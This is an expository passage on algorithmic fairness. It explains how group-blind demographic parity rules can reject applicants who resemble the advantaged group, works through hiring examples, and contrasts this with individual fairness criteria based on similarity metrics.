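# Harm to individuals who resemble another group under group fairness rules, and the case for individual fairness criteria

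## Group fairness rules and the individuals inside the groups

A group fairness rule requires a decision procedure to treat groups of people, such as men and women, equally on average. Suppose an employer's software hires men more often than women, and the employer adjusts it until it hires both at the same rate. The software never receives an applicant's sex, so the adjustment has to use features that differ between the sexes, such as hair length. The adjusted software rejects a woman with short hair and long work experience whom the old version would have hired. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, produced this outcome in simulated hiring data with a published fairness method.

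Her case belongs to the study of algorithmic fairness, which concerns how software that learns from past records should make decisions about people in hiring, lending, university admissions and criminal justice. Researchers in educational testing developed criteria similar to the field's group criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, and computer scientists rediscovered them decades later (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022, *Fairness and Machine Learning*). A review by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, lists demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity among the most widely used criteria. It finds that criteria for individuals remain rarer in deployed systems, largely because designers struggle to specify when two people are similar.

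### Classifiers, scores and proxies

A classifier is a rule that turns a person's recorded features into a decision such as accept or reject. Most classifiers get there by way of a score, the estimated probability that a person has the outcome sought, for example repaying a loan or doing a job well. With X for the features and Y = 1 for having the outcome, the ideal score is

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

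the share of people with features x who turn out to have the outcome. The classifier accepts everyone whose score exceeds a threshold t. If a wrong acceptance costs as much as a wrong rejection, the best threshold is 1/2. Costs are often lopsided, though. A lender that loses six times as much on a defaulter as it earns on a good borrower does best with t = 6/7, the score at which the expected gain, r, equals the expected loss, 6(1 − r).

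A score describes everyone with the same recorded features, so it is not a fact about any one of them. It also reproduces errors in the records it is based on. If managers used to turn away capable women, the records list those women as unsuitable, and a score that fits the records well will rate them as unsuitable too.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not unfairly depend. A proxy is a feature that helps to predict the protected attribute, whether or not it also bears on the outcome. Zip code is the standard American example, because it correlates closely with race. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) point out in *Reranking individuals* that education can also be a proxy, and that employers have good reason to consider it. Hair length is a proxy for sex that employers have no good reason to consider.

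Many weak proxies can together reveal a person's group. If the average of a normally distributed feature differs between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation, a classifier using that feature alone can guess a person's group correctly 54 per cent of the time. With a hundred independent features of this kind, the figure rises to 84 per cent, and with four hundred, to 98 per cent. Barocas and colleagues give the real example of browsing history, where a visit to one website reveals little about a person's sex but a long list of visits reveals a good deal. Deleting the proxies is hardly practical, since almost every useful feature correlates to some degree with some protected attribute.

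### Four group criteria

Ŷ = 1 means that a person is accepted, and A is the person's group. The advantaged group, a, is the one with the higher acceptance rate before any fairness rule applies, and the disadvantaged group, b, is the one with the lower rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that 60 of the men and 30 of the women would do well. The employer's unadjusted rule accepts 50 men and 20 women.

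**Demographic parity**, also called statistical parity, requires equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

The employer meets it by accepting, say, 35 men and 35 women.

**The p-% rule** is a looser version. With q_a and q_b for the two acceptance rates, it requires

q_b / q_a ≥ p/100.

The unadjusted rule has a ratio of 20/50, or 40 per cent. Accepting 40 men and 32 women would bring it to 80 per cent, the figure that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports as a rule of thumb for hiring. Demographic parity requires a ratio of 100 per cent. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) uses a two-sided form, the smaller of q_b/q_a and q_a/q_b, so that a correction cannot overshoot and leave the other group with a much lower acceptance rate.

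**Equal opportunity** compares only people who have the outcome sought:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

An employer who accepts 48 of the 60 capable men and 24 of the 30 capable women satisfies it, at 80 per cent each.

**Equalized odds** adds the same requirement for people who lack the outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The employer would also have to accept unsuitable men and women at the same rate, for example 4 of the 40 men and 7 of the 70 women.

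That last set of decisions accepts 52 men and 31 women, a ratio of 60 per cent, so an employer can satisfy equalized odds and still fail the 80% rule by a wide margin. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds under those names in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They object to demographic parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor, which here would accept exactly the 60 men and 30 women who would do the job well. The objection depends on reliable data about who would do the job well. Zafar and colleagues consider proportional acceptance most useful where past decisions were biased, and potentially misleading where one can check whether those decisions were right.

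### Group-blind and group-aware rules

All four criteria concern the results of a decision rule and do not restrict what information the rule may use. A group-aware rule receives the protected attribute when it decides. The simplest kind uses per-group thresholds, accepting everyone who scores above their group's cutoff. A group-blind rule does not receive the protected attribute when it decides, though its training may have used it. The method of Zafar and colleagues produces a group-blind rule. Training uses each past applicant's sex to find a rule that is accurate and also brings the two groups' results closer together, but the finished rule uses only the other features. Part of the motive for this design is legal, since many countries restrict decisions based on a protected attribute.

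Deleting the protected attribute is a much older idea, but it does not produce parity. One reason is that groups may differ in features that bear on the outcome. If the women in an applicant pool have fewer years of experience on average, a rule based on experience alone will accept fewer of them. The other reason is that software fitted to biased records can use the remaining columns as proxies to recover most of the information in the deleted one. Hardt and colleagues call the idea that deletion is enough "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because of such proxies.

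In a standard set of US census records, about 31 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women earned more than $50,000, so the women's rate was 36 per cent of the men's. Lipton and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to predict high earnings without access to sex. It gave a positive prediction to 25 per cent of the men and 8 per cent of the women, a ratio of 31 per cent before rounding. Removing sex from the data therefore did not close the gap, which grew slightly in relative terms. The experiment does not separate the two causes, and differences in working hours or occupation may explain much of the gap.

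A designer who wants parity therefore has to intervene, and the method depends on the kind of rule. With a group-aware rule, the employer in the example can raise the men's cutoff and lower the women's until 35 people from each group pass. A group-blind rule has one cutoff for everybody. Moving it shifts both groups' hiring rates together, and they are usually equal only when the employer hires everyone or no one, so the designer has to change the score itself. This means giving more weight to features that are more common among women and less to features that are more common among men, such as short hair.

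### What an average leaves open

Each of the four criteria concerns rates, which are averages over a group. In the example, demographic parity requires the employer to accept 35 of the 100 women, and any of about 10²⁷ possible sets of 35 would satisfy it. Equal opportunity requires the employer to accept 24 of the 30 capable women, which still leaves 593,775 ways to choose them. A capable woman therefore knows that most capable women will be accepted, but not whether she will be, even if she is the best of the 30.

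Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019) give a starker case in *Average Individual Fairness*. A society is divided evenly into men and women, and also evenly into blue people and green people. A classifier sends every blue man and every green woman to prison, and no one else. Half of each sex and half of each colour go to prison, so the rates of wrongful imprisonment can be equal across sex and across colour even though two of the four combinations suffer all of the harm. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) named this pattern "fairness gerrymandering" and proposed enforcing parity over a much larger collection of subgroups. That helps, but it cannot guarantee fairness to every individual, because one can always define a subgroup after the fact as the people whom the classifier got wrong, and any imperfect classifier is unfair to them.

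Such a result can occur without anyone intending it. Barocas and colleagues describe a company that hires at the same rate from two groups, choosing carefully in the one it knows well and carelessly in the other. The second group's hires will tend to perform worse, giving the company a track record that seems to justify hiring fewer people from that group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, report that certain firms, audited on whether they invite enough minority candidates to interview, take less care to invite the strongest ones.

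In these hiring cases, the fairness rule disrupts the within-group order, the ranking of a group's members by score before the rule is applied. Suppose three women score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and parity requires the employer to hire two of them. Per-group thresholds select the women at 0.9 and 0.7. A rule that selects the women at 0.7 and 0.4 satisfies demographic parity equally well, but the highest-scoring woman loses her place to the lowest-scoring one. Goethals and colleagues observe that many fairness methods reorder people within each group in this way as a side effect, and that the usual evaluations, which compare accuracy with the gap between groups, do not detect it.

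Legally required audits can also miss this harm. New York City requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools, but Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, notes that the required figures are selection rates and the ratios between them. Those figures would be the same whether the employer hired the short-haired woman or a much weaker female candidate in her place.

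The original order deserves some suspicion of its own, even where no fairness rule has touched it. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, study scores that are calibrated, meaning that of all the people with a score of 0.6, 60 per cent really are qualified. They prove that a simple threshold on such a score can still shortlist someone who is less likely to be qualified than a rejected member of the same group. Suppose a minority makes up a quarter of the applicants at each of two scores, 0.4 and 0.6:

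| Score | Qualified, minority | Qualified, majority | Qualified, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 65% | 60% |

The score is right on average at both levels, and a threshold of 0.5 works well for the majority. Within the minority, however, it rejects the stronger candidates and shortlists the weaker ones. In simulated screening with US census data, Okati and colleagues found that minority members can have a significant chance of being misordered in this way. A fairness rule that changes the order within a group may therefore damage a sound ranking, or it may change one that was already wrong.

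### Three responses

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision receive similar treatment. Dwork and colleagues gave the idea its standard form, which relies on a similarity metric, a measure of how alike two people are for that decision. Their proposal is one response to the short-haired woman's case. Under it, she is entitled to fair treatment as an individual, and equal rates between groups do not satisfy that requirement.

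Lipton and colleagues instead attribute the problem to hiding group membership from the decision rule. They would let the rule openly apply a separate threshold to each group, so that an employer who wants more women hires the highest-scoring women first.

Others would keep group criteria central because individual criteria cannot replace them. Individual criteria depend on a similarity metric, and Benítez-Peña and colleagues warn that if the metric rests on features shaped by past disadvantage, treating similar people similarly may perpetuate the old inequality.

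## How a group-blind parity rule rejects women who resemble men

### Hair length in simulated hiring records

The short-haired woman comes from a simulation by Lipton and colleagues. They generated 2,000 applicants, each equally likely to be a man or a woman, and recorded each applicant's years of work experience and hair length. The men had 11 years of experience on average and the women 5. The women's hair averaged about 17.5 centimetres and the men's about 8. (The paper's printed formulas assign the longer hair and the greater experience to the same sex, but its text and figure do not.) They made past hiring depend on experience alone. An applicant with 9 years had about a 5 per cent chance of being hired, one with 10.2 years had a 50 per cent chance, and one with 12 years had a 99 per cent chance.

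Lipton and colleagues trained classifiers on 70 per cent of the applicants and tested them on the other 600. An ordinary classifier matched 96 per cent of the past hiring decisions and reproduced the gap between the sexes, hiring women at 26 per cent of the men's rate. They then applied the group-blind method of Zafar and colleagues to equalise the hiring rates. The women's rate rose to 105 per cent of the men's, but accuracy fell to 74 per cent, which meant about 130 more wrong decisions among the 600 applicants.

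Accuracy fell so far because the adjusted classifier reached parity by using hair length. The ordinary classifier has a single cutoff in years of experience. In the adjusted one, long hair makes up for missing years and short hair cancels out some of the years an applicant has. As a result, it rejects several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience, whom the old practice would almost certainly have hired, and accepts several long-haired men with too little experience.

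Hair length is a deliberately silly proxy, and the method relied on it because the example had only two features. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives a more realistic case, in which the proxy is field of study. A parity rule can favour applicants from sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalise applicants from sub-fields with more men, such as machine learning, including the women who work there. The paper warns that the incentives such a rule creates may amplify the injustice that motivated it. Women choosing a field would have one more reason to avoid the male-dominated ones.

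These results could still be due to a defect in one training method. Hiring rates are hard to optimise directly, so the method of Zafar and colleagues uses the correlation between sex and the classifier's output as a proxy. A better method might reach parity without harming the short-haired women. One way to test this is to derive the most accurate group-blind rule that satisfies parity, with no restriction on its form, and see whom it rejects.

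### The most accurate group-blind rule

Let r(x) be the score of a person with features x, as before, and let c be the cutoff that the employer would use without a fairness rule. A group-blind rule is a function d(x) that equals 1 if people with features x get the job and 0 if they do not. Values in between stand for a lottery. The employer wants to maximise

U(d) = E[(r(X) − c) d(X)].

Each hire with a score above c adds to this total, and each hire with a score below c subtracts from it. When c is 1/2, the rule with the highest U is also the most accurate.

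Demographic parity restricts the choice of d. Write p_a and p_b for the shares of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups in the population. By Bayes' rule, the advantaged group's acceptance rate is E[d(X) P(a | X)] / p_a, and the disadvantaged group's rate has the same form with b in place of a. The gap between the two rates is therefore

q_a − q_b = E[d(X) Δ(X)], where Δ(x) = P(a | x)/p_a − P(b | x)/p_b.

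Δ(x) measures how much a person looks like a member of the advantaged group. It is positive for features more common in that group, negative for features more common in the other, and zero for features equally common in both. When the groups are the same size, it ranges from −2 to 2.

Parity requires the gap to be zero. A standard way to maximise something under a constraint is to put a price on violating the constraint. Let κ be the price, and consider

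U(d) − κ E[d(X) Δ(X)] = E[(r(X) − c − κΔ(X)) d(X)].

In this expression one person's decision no longer affects anyone else's, so the maximum comes from accepting exactly those people who contribute a positive amount:

accept if r(x) ≥ c + κΔ(x).

At κ = 0 this is the ordinary rule, which hires the advantaged group at a higher rate. As κ rises, the rule rejects more people with positive Δ and hires more people with negative Δ, so the gap shrinks. The employer chooses the κ that makes the gap zero, drawing lots among people exactly at the bar if necessary. No other group-blind rule that satisfies parity has a higher U. Any such rule has a gap of zero and incurs no penalty, so its U equals its penalized total, and the rule above has the highest penalized total.

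Some months before the hair-length simulation appeared, Menon and Williamson (2017) showed in *The cost of fairness in classification* that the best fair classifier uses a threshold that varies from person to person. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove the formula for exact parity between two groups. They conclude that the best group-blind rule in effect relies on an estimate of each person's group.

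The more an applicant looks like a man, the higher the bar, whatever the applicant's sex. A short-haired woman and a short-haired man with the same experience have the same Δ and face the same bar. The derivation also doesn't require features to be relevant to the job, so hair length can decide a case through P(a | x) alone, even if it doesn't help predict performance.

The formula is asymmetric when the disadvantaged group is small. If that group is a tenth of the population, Δ can fall to −10 but rise only to about 1.1. The acceptance threshold then drops a lot for people who resemble the minority and rises only slightly for everyone else. A minority member who resembles the majority is harmed mainly by not getting this reduction.

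### A worked example

In this example, equal numbers of men and women apply for a job. Among the men, 10 per cent score 0.2, 20 per cent score 0.4, 30 per cent score 0.6 and 40 per cent score 0.8. Among the women, the percentages are reversed, at 40, 30, 20 and 10. A score means the same thing for both sexes, so 60 per cent of the men who score 0.6 would do the job well, as would 60 per cent of the women who score 0.6. Eighty per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women have short hair, and within each sex, hair length is unrelated to score.

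With a cutoff of 0.5, the ordinary rule accepts 70 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, and 70 per cent of its decisions are right. The table shows the outcome for each kind of applicant under the best group-blind parity rule, with κ set at 0.1.

| Score | Hair | Share of men | Share of women | Δ | Bar | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | long | 8% | 8% | 0 | 0.50 | accept |
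| 0.8 | short | 32% | 2% | 1.76 | 0.68 | accept |
| 0.6 | long | 6% | 16% | −0.91 | 0.41 | accept |
| 0.6 | short | 24% | 4% | 1.43 | 0.64 | **reject** (before: accept) |
| 0.4 | long | 4% | 24% | −1.43 | 0.36 | **accept** (before: reject) |
| 0.4 | short | 16% | 6% | 0.91 | 0.59 | reject |
| 0.2 | long | 2% | 32% | −1.76 | 0.32 | reject |
| 0.2 | short | 8% | 8% | 0 | 0.50 | reject |

For example, the row for short hair and a score of 0.6 covers 24 per cent of the men and 4 per cent of the women, so 24 out of every 28 people in it are men. Δ is therefore (24/28)/0.5 − (4/28)/0.5, or 1.43. The bar is 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.43, or 0.64, so an applicant at 0.6 just misses it. Δ depends on the score as well as the hair length, because high scores are more common among men.

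Both acceptance rates are now 50 per cent. Any κ between 0.07 and 0.17 produces the same decisions. Accuracy falls from 70 to 64.4 per cent because the rule reverses 28 per cent of the decisions, and each reversal lowers the chance of being right from 60 to 40 per cent.

In a pool of 1,000 women, 40 lose their places and 240 gain one, a net gain of 200. The 40 who lose out all have short hair and a score of 0.6, and 24 of them would have done the job well. The 240 who gain places all have long hair and a score of 0.4, and 96 of them would do the job well. The 10% of women who score 0.8 all keep their places, including those with short hair, who clear the higher cutoff they face. In the simulation, however, some of the most experienced women lost out.

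An employer might try to reach parity more simply, by guessing each applicant's sex from their hair and applying a cutoff suited to that sex. Suppose the employer accepts every short-haired applicant at 0.8 and a third of those at 0.6, along with every long-haired applicant at 0.6 or above and two thirds of those at 0.4. If hair were a perfect guide to sex, this would accept half of each group. Since a fifth of each sex has the less typical hair, it accepts 57 per cent of the men and 43 per cent of the women. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, find that this shortcut generally fails to achieve fairness. To reach parity, a group-blind rule has to favour long-haired applicants more than the shortcut does. In the example, it rejects every short-haired applicant at 0.6, whereas the shortcut rejects two thirds of them.

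### Envy and lost order within a group

The 40 women lost their places while other women with lower scores gained places. Divol and Gaucher call this envy within a group. A classifier is free of it if it never rejects someone the ordinary rule would have accepted while accepting a member of the same group the ordinary rule would have rejected.

They prove that, provided the features leave some doubt about every person's group, the best group-blind parity rule creates such envy if and only if it both rejects some people whom the ordinary rule accepted and accepts some whom the ordinary rule rejected. Everyone who loses a place has a positive Δ, and everyone who gains one has a negative Δ. No set of features belongs to one sex alone, so there are women and men among both the losers and the gainers. In the example, 240 of every 1,000 men lose their places, while 40 long-haired men with lower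 scores gain places. Short-haired men have the same complaint as short-haired women, and there are six times as many of them.

Their other result covers every group-blind score that satisfies parity, including scores far from optimal. Parity is a stronger requirement for a score than for a single decision, because the adjusted scores must have the same distribution in both groups, so that acceptance rates match wherever the employer puts the cutoff. Divol and Gaucher prove that such a score cannot preserve the original order within each group, again provided that the features leave some doubt about group membership and the original scores did not already satisfy parity.

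In the example, a woman with a score of 0.6 outranks 70 per cent of the women, whereas a man with the same score outranks only 30 per cent of the men. An adjustment that kept the order within each sex and gave both sexes the same distribution would have to place her above at least 70 per cent of that distribution and him much lower. A group-blind rule cannot do this if they have the same hair, because it receives identical information about them and must give them the same score.

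A better training method would not have solved the problem in the simulation, because every group-blind method that equalises the whole distribution of scores has to reorder some people. The theorem does not establish how many people move or how far, and in some populations very few may move.

Divol and Gaucher also find that the best group-blind parity rule can reject an applicant when the employer is hiring many people and accept the same applicant when it is hiring fewer. Under an ordinary cutoff, anyone who fails a lenient standard also fails a strict one. The parity rule breaks this pattern in some populations because κ has to change whenever c does.

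One might try to rule out the short-haired woman's rejection by adding a requirement to the fairness rule. In *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, Nachum and Jiang (2019) propose slack-consistency, which requires that each person's chance of acceptance only rise or only fall as the permitted gap between groups shrinks. Their main example is a member of a disadvantaged group whom the classifier accepts without a fairness rule but rejects with one. They argue that this rejection unfairly disadvantages an individual in an attempt to undo the group's disadvantage. They trained simple linear classifiers on income, crime and reoffending data with different permitted gaps, and in most cases even the average prediction for a whole group moved back and forth.

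Slack-consistency does not help the short-haired woman. Under the best group-blind rule, her bar is c + κΔ(x), which rises steadily as the permitted gap shrinks, so her chances only fall. Nachum and Jiang assume that a rule tilted as far as possible towards a person's group would accept that person, but a group-blind rule rejects women who look like men more firmly the further it tilts towards women.

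### Equal opportunity and looser requirements

Equal opportunity counts only capable people, so one might expect it to treat a capable short-haired woman better. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, derive the best group-blind rule for this criterion. In the notation used here, it is

accept if r(x) ≥ c + κ r(x) Δ₁(x), where

Δ₁(x) = P(a | x, Y = 1)/P(a, Y = 1) − P(b | x, Y = 1)/P(b, Y = 1).

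The structure is the same as before. Δ₁ compares how common a person's features are among capable members of the two groups, and the extra factor r(x) appears because only capable people count towards the gap. Hou and Zhang interpret the sign of the correction as the best guess of a person's group, and its size as the confidence in that guess. A capable woman whose features are more common among capable men must still meet a higher threshold.

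A looser requirement, on the ratio of acceptance rates between groups, has a similar but smaller effect. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) show in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* that it also leads to a correction for each person, calculated with a formula that includes the required ratio. Their result extends to several protected attributes at once. If a rule must balance acceptance across combinations of race and sex, a person's acceptance threshold depends on a weighted sum of their probabilities of belonging to each combination.

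In the worked example, the best group-blind rule for each criterion gives these results:

| Requirement | Men accepted | Women accepted | Women who lose a place | Women who gain a place | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | – | – | 70% |
| 80% rule | 66% | 53% | 1.4% | 24% | 66.2% |
| Equal opportunity | 58% | 51% | 2.7% | 24% | 65.3% |
| Demographic parity | 50% | 50% | 4% | 24% | 64.4% |

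In every row, the women who lose have short hair and a score of 0.6. Under the 80% rule and equal opportunity, only some of these women lose, and the rule selects them at random.

The losses shrink faster than the requirement loosens. Under the 80% rule, accepting long-haired applicants at 0.4 closes more of the gap for the same loss of accuracy than rejecting short-haired applicants at 0.6. The best rule therefore accepts as many of the long-haired applicants as it can before it rejects anyone who would otherwise have been hired. These extra acceptances alone bring the women's rate to 73 per cent of the men's, so no woman would lose her place under a 70 per cent target, although the employer would have to hire more people in total. Demographic parity in this example keeps the number of hires unchanged, so every new hire displaces someone.

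When the output is a number, such as a salary offer, designers also have to choose what kind of departure from parity to tolerate. Generali Lince and colleagues compare two penalties. One penalises the distance between the two groups' predictions, which leads to a smooth compromise across the whole population. The other penalises the share of people whose predictions have no match in the other group, which enforces parity for some people while leaving other people's predictions unchanged. Two systems that both achieve partial parity can therefore adjust the predictions of quite different people.

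### How much the features reveal

The harm to the short-haired women depends on how well the features reveal a person's sex. Suppose first that they reveal it fully, so that every man has short hair and every woman has long hair. Δ then takes only two values, 1/p_a for men and −1/p_b for women, and the group-blind rule is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each sex. Lipton and colleagues show more generally that a group-blind rule can reproduce any group-aware rule whenever the group can be computed from the features. In the example, the rule would accept two thirds of the women at 0.4 and reject two thirds of the men at 0.6. Accuracy would be 66 per cent, and no woman would lose her place.

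The rule starts to harm women who resemble men when the features reveal sex only partly, and the harm grows as the features reveal less. Suppose that 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women have short hair. Rejecting the short-haired applicants at 0.6 and accepting the long-haired ones at 0.4 now closes only half of the gap, because many women have short hair and many men have long hair. To close the rest, the rule has to reject short-haired applicants at 0.8, accept long-haired applicants at 0.2, or do some of each. These options are equally accurate. If the employer rejects the short-haired applicants at 0.8, it hires no one with short hair, and 12 per cent of the women lose their places, which is two in five of the women whom the ordinary rule accepted.

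| Short hair among men / women | κ | Accuracy under parity | Women who lose a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0.05 | 66% | none |
| 80% / 20% | 0.07 to 0.17 | 64.4% | 4% |
| 60% / 40% | 0.21 | 56.4% | 8% to 12% |
| 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 50% | depends on the rule |

Hou and Zhang prove a similar general result for equal opportunity. When a rule receives the protected attribute, the multiplier that plays the part of κ stays below a fixed limit, however small a gap the requirement permits. But when the rule is group-blind, in some populations the multiplier grows in inverse proportion to the permitted gap. A weak clue requires a large multiplier, which harms people whom the clue misrepresents.

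This gives employers a reason to collect more proxies. Lipton and colleagues warn that designers can improve the results of a group-blind method by adding features that predict the protected attribute but are irrelevant to the outcome. In the example, an employer who swaps the 60/40 clue for the 80/20 clue gains eight points of accuracy, though neither clue is relevant to the job. The swap also protects most of the women who would otherwise have lost their places. A direct but unreliable record of sex would work the same way. Generali Lince and colleagues show that adding such a record to the features puts the best rule between the group-blind and group-aware rules, depending on how reliable the record is.

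If no feature gives any information about a person's group, Δ is zero for everyone, the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and the ordinary rule already satisfies parity. Parity is harder to satisfy when hair gives no information about group but the score does, because men have higher scores on average. The employer can then equalise the hiring rates only by hiring everyone, hiring no one, or using a strange rule. In the example, one such rule accepts everyone with a score of 0.2 or 0.8 and rejects everyone in between.

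None of these rules is more accurate than a coin toss. When hair is uninformative, r(x) − 1/2 equals a quarter of Δ(x) at every score, so a rule can be more accurate than chance only to the extent that it favours men. Menon and Williamson show that the accuracy lost to a fairness requirement depends on how closely the score aligns with the probability of belonging to a group. Here the two align perfectly, so parity removes all of the score's predictive value.

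## The view that fairness is owed to individuals

An employer might tell the short-haired woman that it now hires women as often as men. Supporters of individual criteria think this doesn't address her complaint. She lost her place while applicants with lower scores gained one, and she doesn't benefit from the jobs that went to other women. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) points out that a group statistic guarantees someone who fares badly only that somebody in another group also fares badly, or that somebody in her own group fares well.

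*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of chest X-rays to argue that group-level adjustments would undermine personalised medicine. Software that reads these X-rays misses far too many illnesses in patients from under-served groups. A hospital could raise the diagnosis rate for those groups by telling more of their members that they have pneumonia, but this helps only if the extra diagnoses go to the people who are ill.

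### Equal rates, wrong people

Dwork and colleagues give three examples in which demographic parity holds and individuals still have an obvious grievance.

"Fairness Through Awareness" describes a problem with requiring equal selection rates across groups, which it calls **reduced utility**. Suppose a minority's culture steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the opposite. A company looking for talent recruits finance graduates at the same rate from both groups. It gets the majority's most talented students but the minority's less talented ones, and the minority's most talented students lose out although nobody meant to harm them. This happens because the company ignores group membership, even though a finance degree is a sign of greater talent only in the majority.

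In the **self-fulfilling prophecy**, an employer deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority, so that their poor performance will later justify hiring fewer people from that minority. Careless hiring can have the same effect.

**Subset targeting** exploits the fact that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets. An advertiser can show an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but choose people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who are very unlikely to want it in the other. If the advertisement is for a good job, all the applicants may come from one group even though equal shares of both groups saw it.

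These examples are objections to demographic parity. The talent-seeking company and the saboteur would both violate equal opportunity, since they accept capable minority members at a lower rate than capable majority members. But in the hiring example, some short-haired women lose their places under equal opportunity too.

### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork and colleagues propose a condition on every pair of people instead. Let d(x, y) be the similarity metric, running from 0 for two people who are alike for the purpose of the decision to 1 for two who are entirely different. Let M(x) be the lottery that the rule gives person x, meaning the probability of each possible outcome. Individual fairness requires

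D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x and y,

where D measures how different two lotteries are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast a result can change as the input changes. When the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two chances of acceptance. Two applicants at distance 0.1 may then have chances of 50 and 60 per cent, but not 50 and 70.

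The condition calls for lotteries because a rule without them can only give people a chance of 0 or 1. Two people who get opposite decisions then differ by 1, which the condition allows only if the metric rates them as entirely different. Real applicants usually form a chain in which each person is close to the next, so a rule without lotteries would have to hire all of them or none. A lottery lets the chance of being hired rise gradually along the chain.

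People's intuitions about lotteries are not very consistent. Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, describes Dwork's puzzle about ten convicted felons and five prison beds. Drawing lots for the beds seems unacceptable. Yet people apparently tolerate a judge who hears the ten cases in random order, imprisons the first five and releases the rest because the prison is full. A sharp cutoff is somewhat like a lottery, since small accidents in a person's record can decide which side they fall on.

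The difference between two chances can be a poor measure when both are small. Chances of 1 and 5 per cent are only four points apart, but one is five times the other. Dwork and colleagues therefore offer a second choice of D, based on the logarithm of the ratio. With this D, no outcome can be more than e^d(x, y) times as likely for one person as for the other. The condition then generalises differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics that limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any published result.

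Many rules satisfy the condition, including one that gives everybody the same chance. To choose among them, let L(x, a) be the loss to the decision-maker when person x receives outcome a, and let M(x)(a) be the probability of that outcome. The best fair rule solves this problem:

minimise the average over x of Σₐ M(x)(a) L(x, a),

subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair,

with the probabilities in each M(x) non-negative and adding up to 1.

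With either choice of D, this is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns. Computers solve such problems efficiently.

In the program, society supplies the metric and the firm supplies the losses. A lender that wants customers with good credit and one that specialises in people with poor credit can both use the same metric. The firm does not need to be trustworthy either. Dwork and colleagues discuss an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 categories, which the bank Capital One used to decide which credit cards to show them. If the sorting satisfies the condition, so does anything the bank does using the category alone, because further processing cannot make two lotteries more different.

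### The hiring example under a similarity metric

The hiring example needs a metric, and the obvious one is the difference between two people's scores. The group-blind parity rule fails under this metric because it accepts long-haired applicants who score 0.6 and rejects short-haired applicants with the same score, although the distance between them is zero. Rescaling the metric would not help, because the distance would still be zero.

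The ordinary cutoff of 0.5 fails too. Applicants at 0.4 and 0.6 are only 0.2 apart, and their chances are 0 and 1.

To find the best rule that passes, write m(s) for the chance of acceptance at score s. A quarter of all applicants have each of the four scores. Rejecting everyone would be right half the time. Accepting an applicant at 0.8 instead of rejecting them raises the chance of being right from 20 to 80 per cent, a gain of 0.6, and the other scores work the same way. Accuracy is therefore

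½ + ¼ [0.6 m(0.8) + 0.2 m(0.6) − 0.2 m(0.4) − 0.6 m(0.2)].

The bracket equals 0.6 [m(0.8) − m(0.2)] + 0.2 [m(0.6) − m(0.4)]. The fairness condition limits the two differences to 0.6 and 0.2, so the bracket cannot exceed 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4, and accuracy cannot exceed 60 per cent. A rule that accepts each person with probability equal to their score reaches that limit, accepting 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. Raising or lowering everyone's chance by the same amount, up to 0.2, gives equally accurate rules, so the employer keeps some control over the number of hires. The gap between men's and women's acceptance rates is 20 points under all of these rules, and the fairness condition does not require the employer to close it.

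Under the lottery, the short-haired woman at 0.6 has a 60 per cent chance of the job instead of certain rejection, the same chance as every man and every long-haired woman with her score. But more of the women whom the ordinary rule accepted lose their places than under the group-blind parity rule. Out of 1,000 women, 100 lose their places on average (80 at 0.6 and 20 at 0.8), compared with 40 under the parity rule. The lottery is therefore an improvement for someone who objects that hair length decided which women lost jobs, but not for someone who objects that capable women lost them.

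Much of the loss of accuracy comes from the scale of the metric. If the regulator multiplies every difference in score by five and caps the result at 1, applicants at 0.4 and 0.6 are at distance 1, the ordinary cutoff meets the fairness criterion, and accuracy returns to 70 per cent. Applicants with equal scores are at distance 0 under both metrics, but a difference of 0.2 counts for more under the second. An employer cannot determine from its records how much that difference should count.

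### Merit

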